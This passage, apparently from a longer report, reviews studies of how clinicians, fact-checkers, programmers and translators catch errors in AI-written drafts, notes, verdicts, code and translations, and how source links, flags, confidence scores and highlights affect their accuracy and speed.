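A clinician has more to check in an AI-written draft than in an AI's reading of a scan, because many of the draft's statements should match what the patient said or what the medical record contains. She can make that comparison herself, and software can do part of it.

### Doctors reviewing drafts without help

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed drafts for 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure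 to notice urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it and still left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would overestimate how well its doctors were checking.

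Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Most of the drafts were sound, but a tool that is usually right can still be unsafe if its reviewers miss most of its errors. Checking is also less worthwhile when it catches few errors. In the imaginary clinic, where an error takes 100 minutes to correct and a check takes five, checking saves time on average only if the chance of error is above 15% when checks catch a third of errors, or above 6.25% when they catch 80%.

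Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts had no errors. If so, doctors could become even less vigilant with better drafts than those in the experiment, 22% of which were faulty. That is close to the 20% of Stanford's drafts in which Chen and colleagues' second model flagged an error. But every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have missed the child's emergency when writing their own reply.

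Clinicians seem to be more cautious in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers cited by TechTarget estimated that reviewing a draft added about 135% to the time spent on a message, although they could not be certain which drafts clinicians had read. Dartmouth reports that errors and unnecessary details can add to doctors' editing time.

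Better drafts may not save time if the doctor still has to check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. The reviews took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the content and verified all of it.

### What there is to catch

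An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinician's note from a recording or transcript of the consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for errors in the resulting 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings, many with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others.

A language model searched every note 12 times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 that survived include many repeats and represent roughly 265 distinct errors. These errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The rate was 24.8% when invented identities and dates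 were excluded, some of which a scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided.

Several kinds of error could affect a patient's treatment:

- Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone consultations. In one case, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding.
- Notes contained wrong medicines and allergies. One halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
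- Plans appeared as completed actions. One note said that the patient had had a heart tracing that the clinic had yet to book, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checker was about what counted as an error. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When Fox and colleagues told one of the same models to count anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5%. Two scribe companies could therefore publish very different error rates for equally good products.

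Clinicians' judgements did not settle which standard was right. One of the study's authors, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they saw. But they also upheld all 13 candidates that the researchers had mixed in after the panel rejected them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the candidates were real errors or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. If the second explanation is right, clinicians may rely too much on an automatic checker as well as on the draft.

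Because about three in ten notes contain errors, the imaginary clinic would have to check every note. Knowing which parts to check would help more than a confidence score for the whole note. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to look closely at medicines and allergies, examination findings, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis they gave the patient, and plans that the note records as done. This advice is free, but it covers the same parts of every note, whether or not they contain an error.

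### Links, record checks and flags

The simplest verification aid links each statement to its source. When a clinician clicks on a statement such as "carvedilol 25 mg twice daily", the software shows a possible supporting passage from the transcript or medical record. It gives no verdict, so she decides whether the passage supports the statement. Researchers have also tested this approach with fact-checkers.

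A second kind of aid does give a verdict. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe VeriFact, which checks a draft against the patient's electronic record one fact at a time. For example, "She takes ibuprofen and has no allergies" contains two facts, and the record may support only one. The clinician can then concentrate on the statements that the record contradicts or doesn't mention. A scribe's note also needs comparing with the transcript, because the record won't contain a symptom that the patient reported for the first time that day.

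Fox and colleagues cite a test in which the best version of an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. Agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker distinguishes wrong statements from correct ones, because if only 5% of statements were wrong, a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians 95% of the time.

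A third kind of aid flags doubtful statements. Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. It works in four steps:

1. A language model rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the system averages the ratings.
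2. The developers run the system on old documents in which a stronger model has already labelled the unsupported sentences. They choose the threshold that produces the fewest flags while keeping missed errors within a target. With 350 documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 documents may contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.
3. In a new summary, every sentence with a score at or below the threshold gets a red flag.
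4. The model also rates how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it. Sentences that seem important and missing get blue flags, based on two thresholds chosen together.

CARE uses a conformal method, as answer sets do, so its guarantee holds on average across documents similar to those used for calibration, not for each document. The guarantee also depends on the stronger model's labels. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents, and the system flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

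Bedi and colleagues give the example of a man with heart failure who became breathless while playing tennis. CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences in his summary. Two of those six were unsupported, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure, which nobody had given. It also flagged six of the 38 turns in the conversation, including both important turns that the summary had left out. A clinician could therefore read 12 passages instead of 71 and find all four errors.

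However, most of the flags in this example were false alarms, and that seems to be typical. By Bedi and colleagues' figures, about 28% of the red flags on summaries of doctor–patient conversations marked a sentence that was actually unsupported. That is close to the rate in Getty's alarm experiment at which people responded slowly, when 25% of alarms were real. On long documents, there were too many blue flags to save the clinician much reading. The source for a hospital discharge summary averaged 359 sentences and the system flagged about 236 of them, so the clinician would still have to read two-thirds of it.

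### A controlled test of flags

Few controlled experiments seem to measure both the errors clinicians catch with such aids and the time they take. The best evidence comes from a small experiment by Bedi and colleagues, in which three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries, some of them randomly assigned to have flags. The clinicians highlighted important information that was missing and then edited the summary. GPT-5's labels were used to determine which omissions were real, and they agreed with clinicians' labels almost as well as two clinicians' labels agreed with each other.

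| Result | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise the increase from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this counts a flagged omission as found even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by about ten percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions and, judging by these figures, clinicians did not highlight about a third of those. They may have had trouble picking out the real omissions, because only 17.7% of the blue flags marked one.

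The flags do not seem to have made clinicians careless about the rest of the source. Clinicians found about 52% of the omissions that CARE had not flagged, compared with 50% of all omissions without flags. However, these clinicians co-authored the study and may have been unusually alert to the system's mistakes.

The flags did not clearly improve the final summaries. In an automated check, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians changed unsupported sentences about as often when CARE had missed them (58%) as when it had flagged them (51%), so the red flags probably did not cause the increase from 47% to 56%. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, so flags could have had little effect on those summaries.

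The experiment therefore does not show that flags reduced errors in the final summaries. With only 75 reviews and three clinicians, it could easily have missed a useful improvement. It also did not test source links, which might help more than flags because clinicians can use them to resolve a doubt that a flag only raises.

### Missing information

AI checkers are much better at finding false statements than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 500 pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. In 298 pairs, the faulty note left out something from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact. Eight versions of an AI checker read the transcript and rated the notes. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling faulty notes from their correct versions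 when a fact was added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

When the checkers saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of them reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones. Changing the wording of the instructions or letting several checkers vote did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine.

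Breaking that question into many smaller ones helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt with the same instructions caught 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods had a d′ of about 1.2, so the single prompt mainly made the model more likely to flag notes, not better at distinguishing notes with omissions from complete ones.

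Either way, most omissions still got through. Both methods also failed if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and about a third of the facts in these notes appeared more than once. If a diagnosis was missing from the plan but mentioned under the patient's history, neither method would flag it, and a colleague who read only the plan would not see it.

Clinicians may not have the same weakness. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both. This suggests that software could check the statements in a note while the clinician, who was present at the consultation, considers what is missing. However, a clinician might assume that a note without flags is complete. A label such as "statements checked; omissions not checked" might reduce that risk.

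Even a perfect comparison with the transcript finds only what somebody mentioned, so it would not have suggested the pregnancy question in Dartmouth's example. Similarly, for the two most dangerous drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment, a link to the parent's message would have shown the child's symptoms, but the doctor would still have had to recognise them as signs of a diabetic emergency. Links and record checks are therefore better suited to clinical notes, which should reflect what happened, than to replies that require a new medical judgement.

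### Real quotations for the wrong claim

A source link can mislead even when the quotation is real, because the quotation may not support the claim. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches clinical notes for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer and for a family history of the disease. The system must quote evidence from the note for each finding it reports. One part checks that the quotation appears in the note, and another uses a language model to judge whether the quotation supports the finding.

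In one case, the system reported abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation was accurate, but it described rectal bleeding. A check for invented quotations would have missed the error, and a hurried clinician might have missed it too after clicking the link and finding a real passage about the patient's bowels.

Such mismatches were much more common than invented quotations. The system sent 367 of its 4,033 answers back for correction. It flagged 222 of these for evidence that did not properly support the claim, but only eight for quotations with no basis in the note and another 46 for quotations that matched it only weakly. These counts come from the system's own checks, not from clinicians, and many of the answers stayed the same when rechecked. The system used a small language model, so the exact proportions may not apply to commercial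 scribes.

The problem could easily arise with the surgeon's fasting advice. If the draft tells a cataract patient to fast for six hours, the software might link this to the hospital's protocol for general anaesthesia. The protocol would include a six-hour fast, but it wouldn't apply to a patient having a local anaesthetic. To catch the error, the surgeon must check both that the number matches and that the source covers this patient. Showing her the heading and surrounding text would help more than showing only the matching sentence.

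Hooman and colleagues' checks increased the share of reported findings that were correct from 76% to 85%. They did not help the system find more of the symptoms and family histories in the notes, and it still missed about 30% of them. The researchers also looked for missed findings by flagging 571 "no" answers that the model was uncertain about. Only 53 of these (9.3%) were wrong, compared with roughly 6% of all its "no" answers, so the model's uncertainty was a weak guide to what it had missed.

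### What official guidance expects

Official guidance relies on clinicians to catch these errors. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which dealt directly with scribes or AI-written clinical notes. Those 13 treat AI-written text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it, and make that review the central safeguard. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". According to Fox and colleagues' census, a scribe that summarises consultations does not count as a medical device in Great Britain, provided that a clinician reviews the summaries.

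The documents give much less detail on how a clinician should review a note or how long the review should take. Australian guidance mentions invented diagnoses and missing treatment steps as possible errors, a Welsh health board warns that an AI scribe may confuse "does" with "does not", and NHS England warns about automation bias. But a clinician who knows about these risks still has to find the errors. Atiku argues that guidance should define a reasonable standard of checking and protect time for it.

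Guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than a general duty to check, calling for software that marks unreviewed text and prevents anyone from disclosing it until a clinician has verified it. This would stop a note from bypassing review altogether, but a clinician could still approve a note that she had barely read.

Experience with a scribe can also become outdated. A testing programme in south-west England found that every product it tried made errors in summaries, and that accuracy changed as companies updated their software. A clinician who had learned to trust a scribe's record of medicines might need to check it closely again after an update, which she might not know about.

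### Selective checking or complacency?

Clinicians who use AI to write documents say they do not check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line. Almost two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

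Checking 70% of AI-written documents could be sensible. A clinician might read every discharge summary closely but skim a translated appointment letter, where an error would do less harm. Or she might check less because she has become used to the AI being right. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 documents, ten of which contain an error, and each checks 70. One chooses documents that include nine of the errors, while the other chooses at random and includes seven on average. If each check catches 80% of errors, the first catches an average of 7.2 and the second 5.6, but both would give the same answer in the survey.

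Clinicians who trusted AI more reported checking less of its output. This does not show complacency, since some may have trusted AI more because they used it for easier documents. Those who had found a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues see this as consistent with clinicians becoming more careful after an error, but clinicians who check more also have more chances to find one. The percentages are the clinicians' own estimates, and nobody compared them with how much the clinicians actually checked.

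The census of scribes gives some idea of how well a clinician would have to choose which notes to check. Suppose 31 of 100 notes contain an error and she leaves 30 unchecked. Under the imaginary clinic's 6.25% threshold, that is reasonable only if fewer than two of those 30 contain an error. If she chose them at random, about nine would. If her checks caught only a third of errors, the threshold would be 15%, and she could reasonably leave about four notes with errors unchecked. ChatGPT's letters may contain fewer errors than the scribes' notes, and many errors take far less than 100 minutes to fix, so checking only 70% may be more reasonable than this example suggests.

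Biro and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that clinicians choose well which drafts to read closely. Seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, even though two of the drafts failed to address medical emergencies. But we cannot tell from an unchanged draft whether the doctor decided not to read it closely or read every line and missed the error. More checking would help a doctor who did not read closely, but one who read every line would need a better way to check.

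## Experiments on checking AI-written facts, code and translations

Almost anyone can look up a statement about lakes or vitamins, so researchers studying how people check AI-written facts can recruit hundreds of people instead of a handful of clinicians. Code and translations need more specialised reviewers, but researchers can plant errors in a translation or run tests on a program to see what the reviewers missed.

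### Sending the least certain sentences to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested deferral and displays together at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might be that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the ground truth.

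A version of Gemini trained to check facts then judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. These scores were fairly well calibrated, although Ding found with GPT-4.1 that agreement between runs can be a poor guide to accuracy.

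The AI's verdicts were right on 87.7% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues also had 475 online workers check the sentences without the AI's help. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the five or six workers who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then combined the AI's and the workers' verdicts by accepting the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the workers' majority verdict. The combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, significantly more than the AI alone.

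Deferral helped because people were more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences. On the 280 sentences that went to people, their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI's verdict. On the remaining sentences, according to the published figures, people were right about 82% of the time and the AI about 92%. The AI's accuracy was therefore about 32 percentage points lower on the uncertain sentences than on the rest, compared with a drop of about 11 points for people.

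The 280 sentences made up 15% of the total but contained about 47% of the AI's errors. The other 125 or so errors had confidence scores above 62%, so no person would have reviewed them. Even if people had reviewed the 280 sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it, so the gain of 1.6 percentage points is probably somewhat too high. A range of cut-offs below 74% also did better than the AI alone, so the benefit does not depend on that exact cut-off. People who rated the sentences later, without help, brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% with the same cut-off. But the sentences and confidence scores were also the same, so this result does not show how well the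 cut-off would work on new sentences.

### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people were already more accurate than the AI on them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences for which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence score. The last group saw two of the AI's outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

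On the 280 least certain sentences, individual people without help were right 67.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help raised it significantly. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the opposing arguments.

The p-value of 0.023 for quotations is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of the nine worked, the chance that at least one would appear to help this much would still be up to about one in ten. Quotations did significantly better than both the opposing arguments and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other six kinds of help.

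The table shows why a display with more information did no better. It separates sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly. The d′ and criterion values are calculated from these percentages, and a higher criterion means that people's answers tended to match the AI's. The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | d′ | Criterion |
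|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made people agree with the AI more often. They were hardly better than people with no help at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Quotations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and didn't measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong, though the groups were too small to rule out a drop of perhaps five percentage points.

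Quotations may have done little harm partly because the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. For example, it might find a page with the correct vitamin content of strawberries and then compare it with the wrong daily requirement. A person who sees only the page can do the comparison correctly. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, whatever the quality of its quotations, so they did not test how people respond to misleading evidence.

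People over-relied on the verdict even though the interface warned them in several places that the AI's information could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on the items the AI got wrong than those who had no help.

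### What the confidence score added

People who saw only a verdict and its confidence score also relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was roughly 53%, significantly lower than the 61.5% for people without help. This does not show that the score caused the problem, because people who saw a verdict without a score also did worse than people without help on the AI's errors, though not significantly, and the difference in accuracy between the two verdict groups may have been small. Among people who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict, adding the score lowered agreement with the AI's right verdicts from 86% to 84% and seems to have slightly lowered agreement with its wrong ones.

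The score also gave people little useful information about the 280 sentences. It appeared as a word and a rounded number, such as "low (65%)", and was always between 50% and 62% for these sentences. Even at 62%, the AI was less likely to be right than an average person working alone. A reviewer who understood this would have given the AI's verdict little weight on every sentence, so small differences in the score could not have helped her much.

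A later round of the experiment was a better test because people rated sentences from the AI's whole range of confidence. They saw many scores in the nineties, so a score of 55% should have stood out as a warning. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people without help. This suggests that a low confidence score does not reliably stop people from following the AI's verdict, at least when the verdict comes with persuasive reasoning.

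Even this round tested only part of what a confidence score could do, because deferral had already used most of the information in the score before people saw it in the final system. Similarly, if a hospital sent only its least certain drafts to doctors, showing the score beside each draft would probably add little. If doctors had to review every draft, the score could still help them decide which to check first.

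### Practice and the cost of more reviewers

To test deferral with quotations, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who could see them. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose significantly, from 89.3% without help to 91.3%.

However, the people in this comparison differed in more than the help they had. Everyone from the earlier rounds could join the group that saw quotations, so many of its members may have had practice. Individual accuracy without help on all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third, when the workers were more experienced. Practice may explain the rise, but less able workers may also have dropped out.

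Once the unaided workers were this good, quotations no longer helped significantly. Deferral reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. The 91.3% is therefore good evidence that people and the AI together can do better than the AI alone, but weaker evidence that the quotations added the last two percentage points. A trial with new reviewers could also lead a company to buy a tool that its reviewers would no longer need once they had more experience.

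The workers came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers had selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. The workers had no particular knowledge of the subjects they checked. An eye surgeon reading about cataracts might be more like the practised workers than the new ones, and so benefit less from quotations. Or she might benefit more, because she could tell whether a quotation applied to her patient.

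Majority verdicts also take a lot of labour. People who saw quotations completed about 15 ratings an hour. By the published figures, one rating for each of the 280 sentences would take about 19 hours and leave 41 fewer errors than the AI alone, which is 28 minutes of work per error removed. Five or six ratings per sentence would take about 104 hours and leave 67 fewer errors, so the additional ratings would take more than three hours for each further error removed. In the imaginary clinic, where an error takes 100 minutes to correct, one reviewer per uncertain draft would be worthwhile but five would not.

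### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar difference between showing people evidence and giving them the AI's conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be misleading. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw an explanation by ChatGPT based on the same passages, and some saw both. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

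| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Without any help, people were right 61% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got right and 49% of the time on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and people worked much faster with explanations. But people given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no help. Some said the explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

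Giving people both the passages and the explanation did not solve this. They took slightly longer than people with passages alone, so they evidently read some of the evidence, but they were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. People's accuracy rose to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong but fell to 73% on those it got right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposing arguments also avoided over-reliance without making people more accurate.

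Both experiments suggest how accurate an AI must be for showing its verdict to help. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people were eight percentage points more accurate with an explanation than with passages when the AI was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to any AI, explanations would improve accuracy over passages only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. The same calculation for Jain and colleagues' uncertain sentences, comparing quotations alone with quotations plus reasoning and verdict, gives a threshold of about 74%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, so withholding its verdict made sense.

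Above about 70%, a verdict makes people more accurate, but they may be no better than the AI. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 78% for ChatGPT. If accuracy is all that matters and people are no better than this, an organisation would do best to accept the AI's answer when it is likely to be right and give reviewers evidence without a verdict when it isn't. This would not suit a clinic that wants a doctor to approve every message. The doctor could read the evidence before opening the AI's verdict, although neither experiment tested that order.

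The evidence also has to be easy to see. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI's verdict on factual claims, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or certain, but those who got an explanation used the documents less.

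Participants in the pilot study were so interested in the documents that they often ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore stopped asking participants whether each claim was true and instead asked them whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim. People who are curious about an experiment may read more than people at work. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people opened the sources for an AI's answers only 22–28% of the time. Showing a quotation on the screen, as Jain and colleagues' display does, avoids some of this problem.

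### Highlighting doubtful code

Software can highlight the parts of an output most likely to be wrong. For AI-written code, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting the tokens to which the model gave a low probability with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

The words to which a model gives a low probability can be very different from the words programmers are likely to change. The name of a new variable, for example, may have a low probability just because many other names would do. In one task, the program had to convert numbers to base 7, and the AI's code wrongly added a zero to every result. Highlighting low-probability words marked several correct ones, such as "if" and "return", but missed the zero, while highlighting predicted changes marked only the zero.

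Thirty programmers at a technology company each completed three short tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. They had up to ten minutes per task and could test their code as they went.

| Highlights | Average minutes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 | 30% |
| Tokens likely to need changing | 8.6 | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the predicted changes than with the low-probability highlights, but the advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. Many programmers ran out of time, which probably made the differences in speed look smaller than they were.

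Highlights affected what people edited only when they marked something worth changing. Programmers changed or deleted 65% of the tokens that the prediction highlighted, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlighting. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% with highlighting and 23% without. The programmers seem to have quickly learned that the low-probability highlights were of little use. This was easier for them than for most reviewers because they could run the code.

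To produce the better highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the AI's code for the tasks, then highlighted the tokens that most of them had changed. A company could not do this for code that the AI has just written. It could train a model on past corrections, but the model would learn to highlight the errors that programmers usually notice rather than the ones they usually miss. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead uses pairs of faulty programs and small repairs to work on calibrated confidence scores for individual lines and tokens.

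Highlights cannot mark code that is missing. The base 7 program also lacked code to handle one special case, which the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with the better highlights removed the zero, passed the tests and submitted code that still had this fault. Three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of 11 with none did the same, so the highlights may not have caused the oversight. But several programmers said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

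Some newer tools do more than highlight uncertain code. *HiLDe* (2025) highlights uncertain tokens and also shows alternative code with an explanation of the differences. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) describes a tool that translates the code into plain language and asks the user specific questions about what it should do. This may reveal errors caused by a vague request, which highlighting can miss because the model can assign high probability to code that does the wrong thing.

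### Highlighting translations

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights on 24 professional translators, who are closer to expert reviewers than online workers are. The translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Six worked without highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources: a model trained to find translation errors, the translation system's own uncertainty, or edits by other professionals.

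The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and reversed meanings. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with highlights, depending on the source of the highlights. That is about 13 to 15 more corrections out of 78 chances. The gain is useful if it holds up, but each group had only six translators, so a few careful people could account for much of it.

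The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators who had them corrected only 60% of the errors. One reason may be that the highlights covered 16% to 20% of the text, and most of the highlighted text was not worth changing. Some translators said the highlights were often wrong and distracting, and some ignored them and checked every sentence instead.

The uncertainty highlights worked better here than in the programming experiment partly because Sarti and colleagues measured uncertainty differently. They ran the translation system ten times with random parts of its network switched off and highlighted the words whose probability varied most. In preliminary tests, this measure matched professionals' corrections two to three times as well as low probability did. It also matched the corrections at least as well as the model trained to find errors did,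 so a good uncertainty measure may not need examples of past mistakes.

The finished translations were not necessarily better overall, despite the gain on planted errors. Other professionals later checked part of the text for remaining errors. The table gives the average number of major errors per translator.

| Highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 24 |
| Other professionals' changes | 6 | 32 |
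| Trained model | 28 | 30 |
| System's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

No kind of highlight reduced major errors in both languages, and the trained model's highlights were associated with more errors in both. Each figure comes from only three translators, so these differences may reflect the individuals more than the highlights. They are still a reason not to judge a display only by errors that researchers planted. The highlights had no consistent effect on speed either. Many translators worked more slowly with them on medical texts and faster on social media posts, possibly because looking up a doubtful medical term takes longer than fixing an awkward phrase.

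Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results on the planted errors suggest that some of them were wrong, so reviewers can underrate a display as well as overrate it.

Highlights are little help to a reviewer who cannot judge the highlighted words. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Each person judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one of four kinds of help. Error highlights from the trained model that Sarti and colleagues also used did not significantly improve the decisions, but a language model's written assessment of the translation did, as did a translation back into English.

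The best results came from a table of questions about the original text, each answered once from the English original and once from the translation turned back into English. If the original said to isolate for ten days and the translation said two, the reader would see both answers to the question of how long to isolate. The table gave no verdict on the translation, but it let readers who did not know the other language see such errors for themselves. People with the table made significantly better decisions than people with highlights or written assessments, and they also rated it the most helpful and the least demanding.

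## Reviewing under time pressure

Quotations, source links and comparison tables help only if a reviewer has time to read them. She may lack that time because she has a deadline for each case, like the drivers who had seven seconds to take over from the car. She may have a second task, like the students who replaced coolant while watching for faulty containers. Or she may have more cases than she can review properly in a day, which is the usual problem for a doctor with a full inbox.

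How much an uncertainty display can help depends on the kind of time pressure. A doctor with a long queue can spend less time on drafts with high confidence scores and more on doubtful ones. If every draft has its own ten-second limit, she can't move time from one to another, so the display loses much of its value. Most experiments on AI advice and time pressure use per-item limits, which are easier to control than a queue.

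### When the queue is too long

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review, gives a condition for whether reviewers can keep up:

V × L ≤ C

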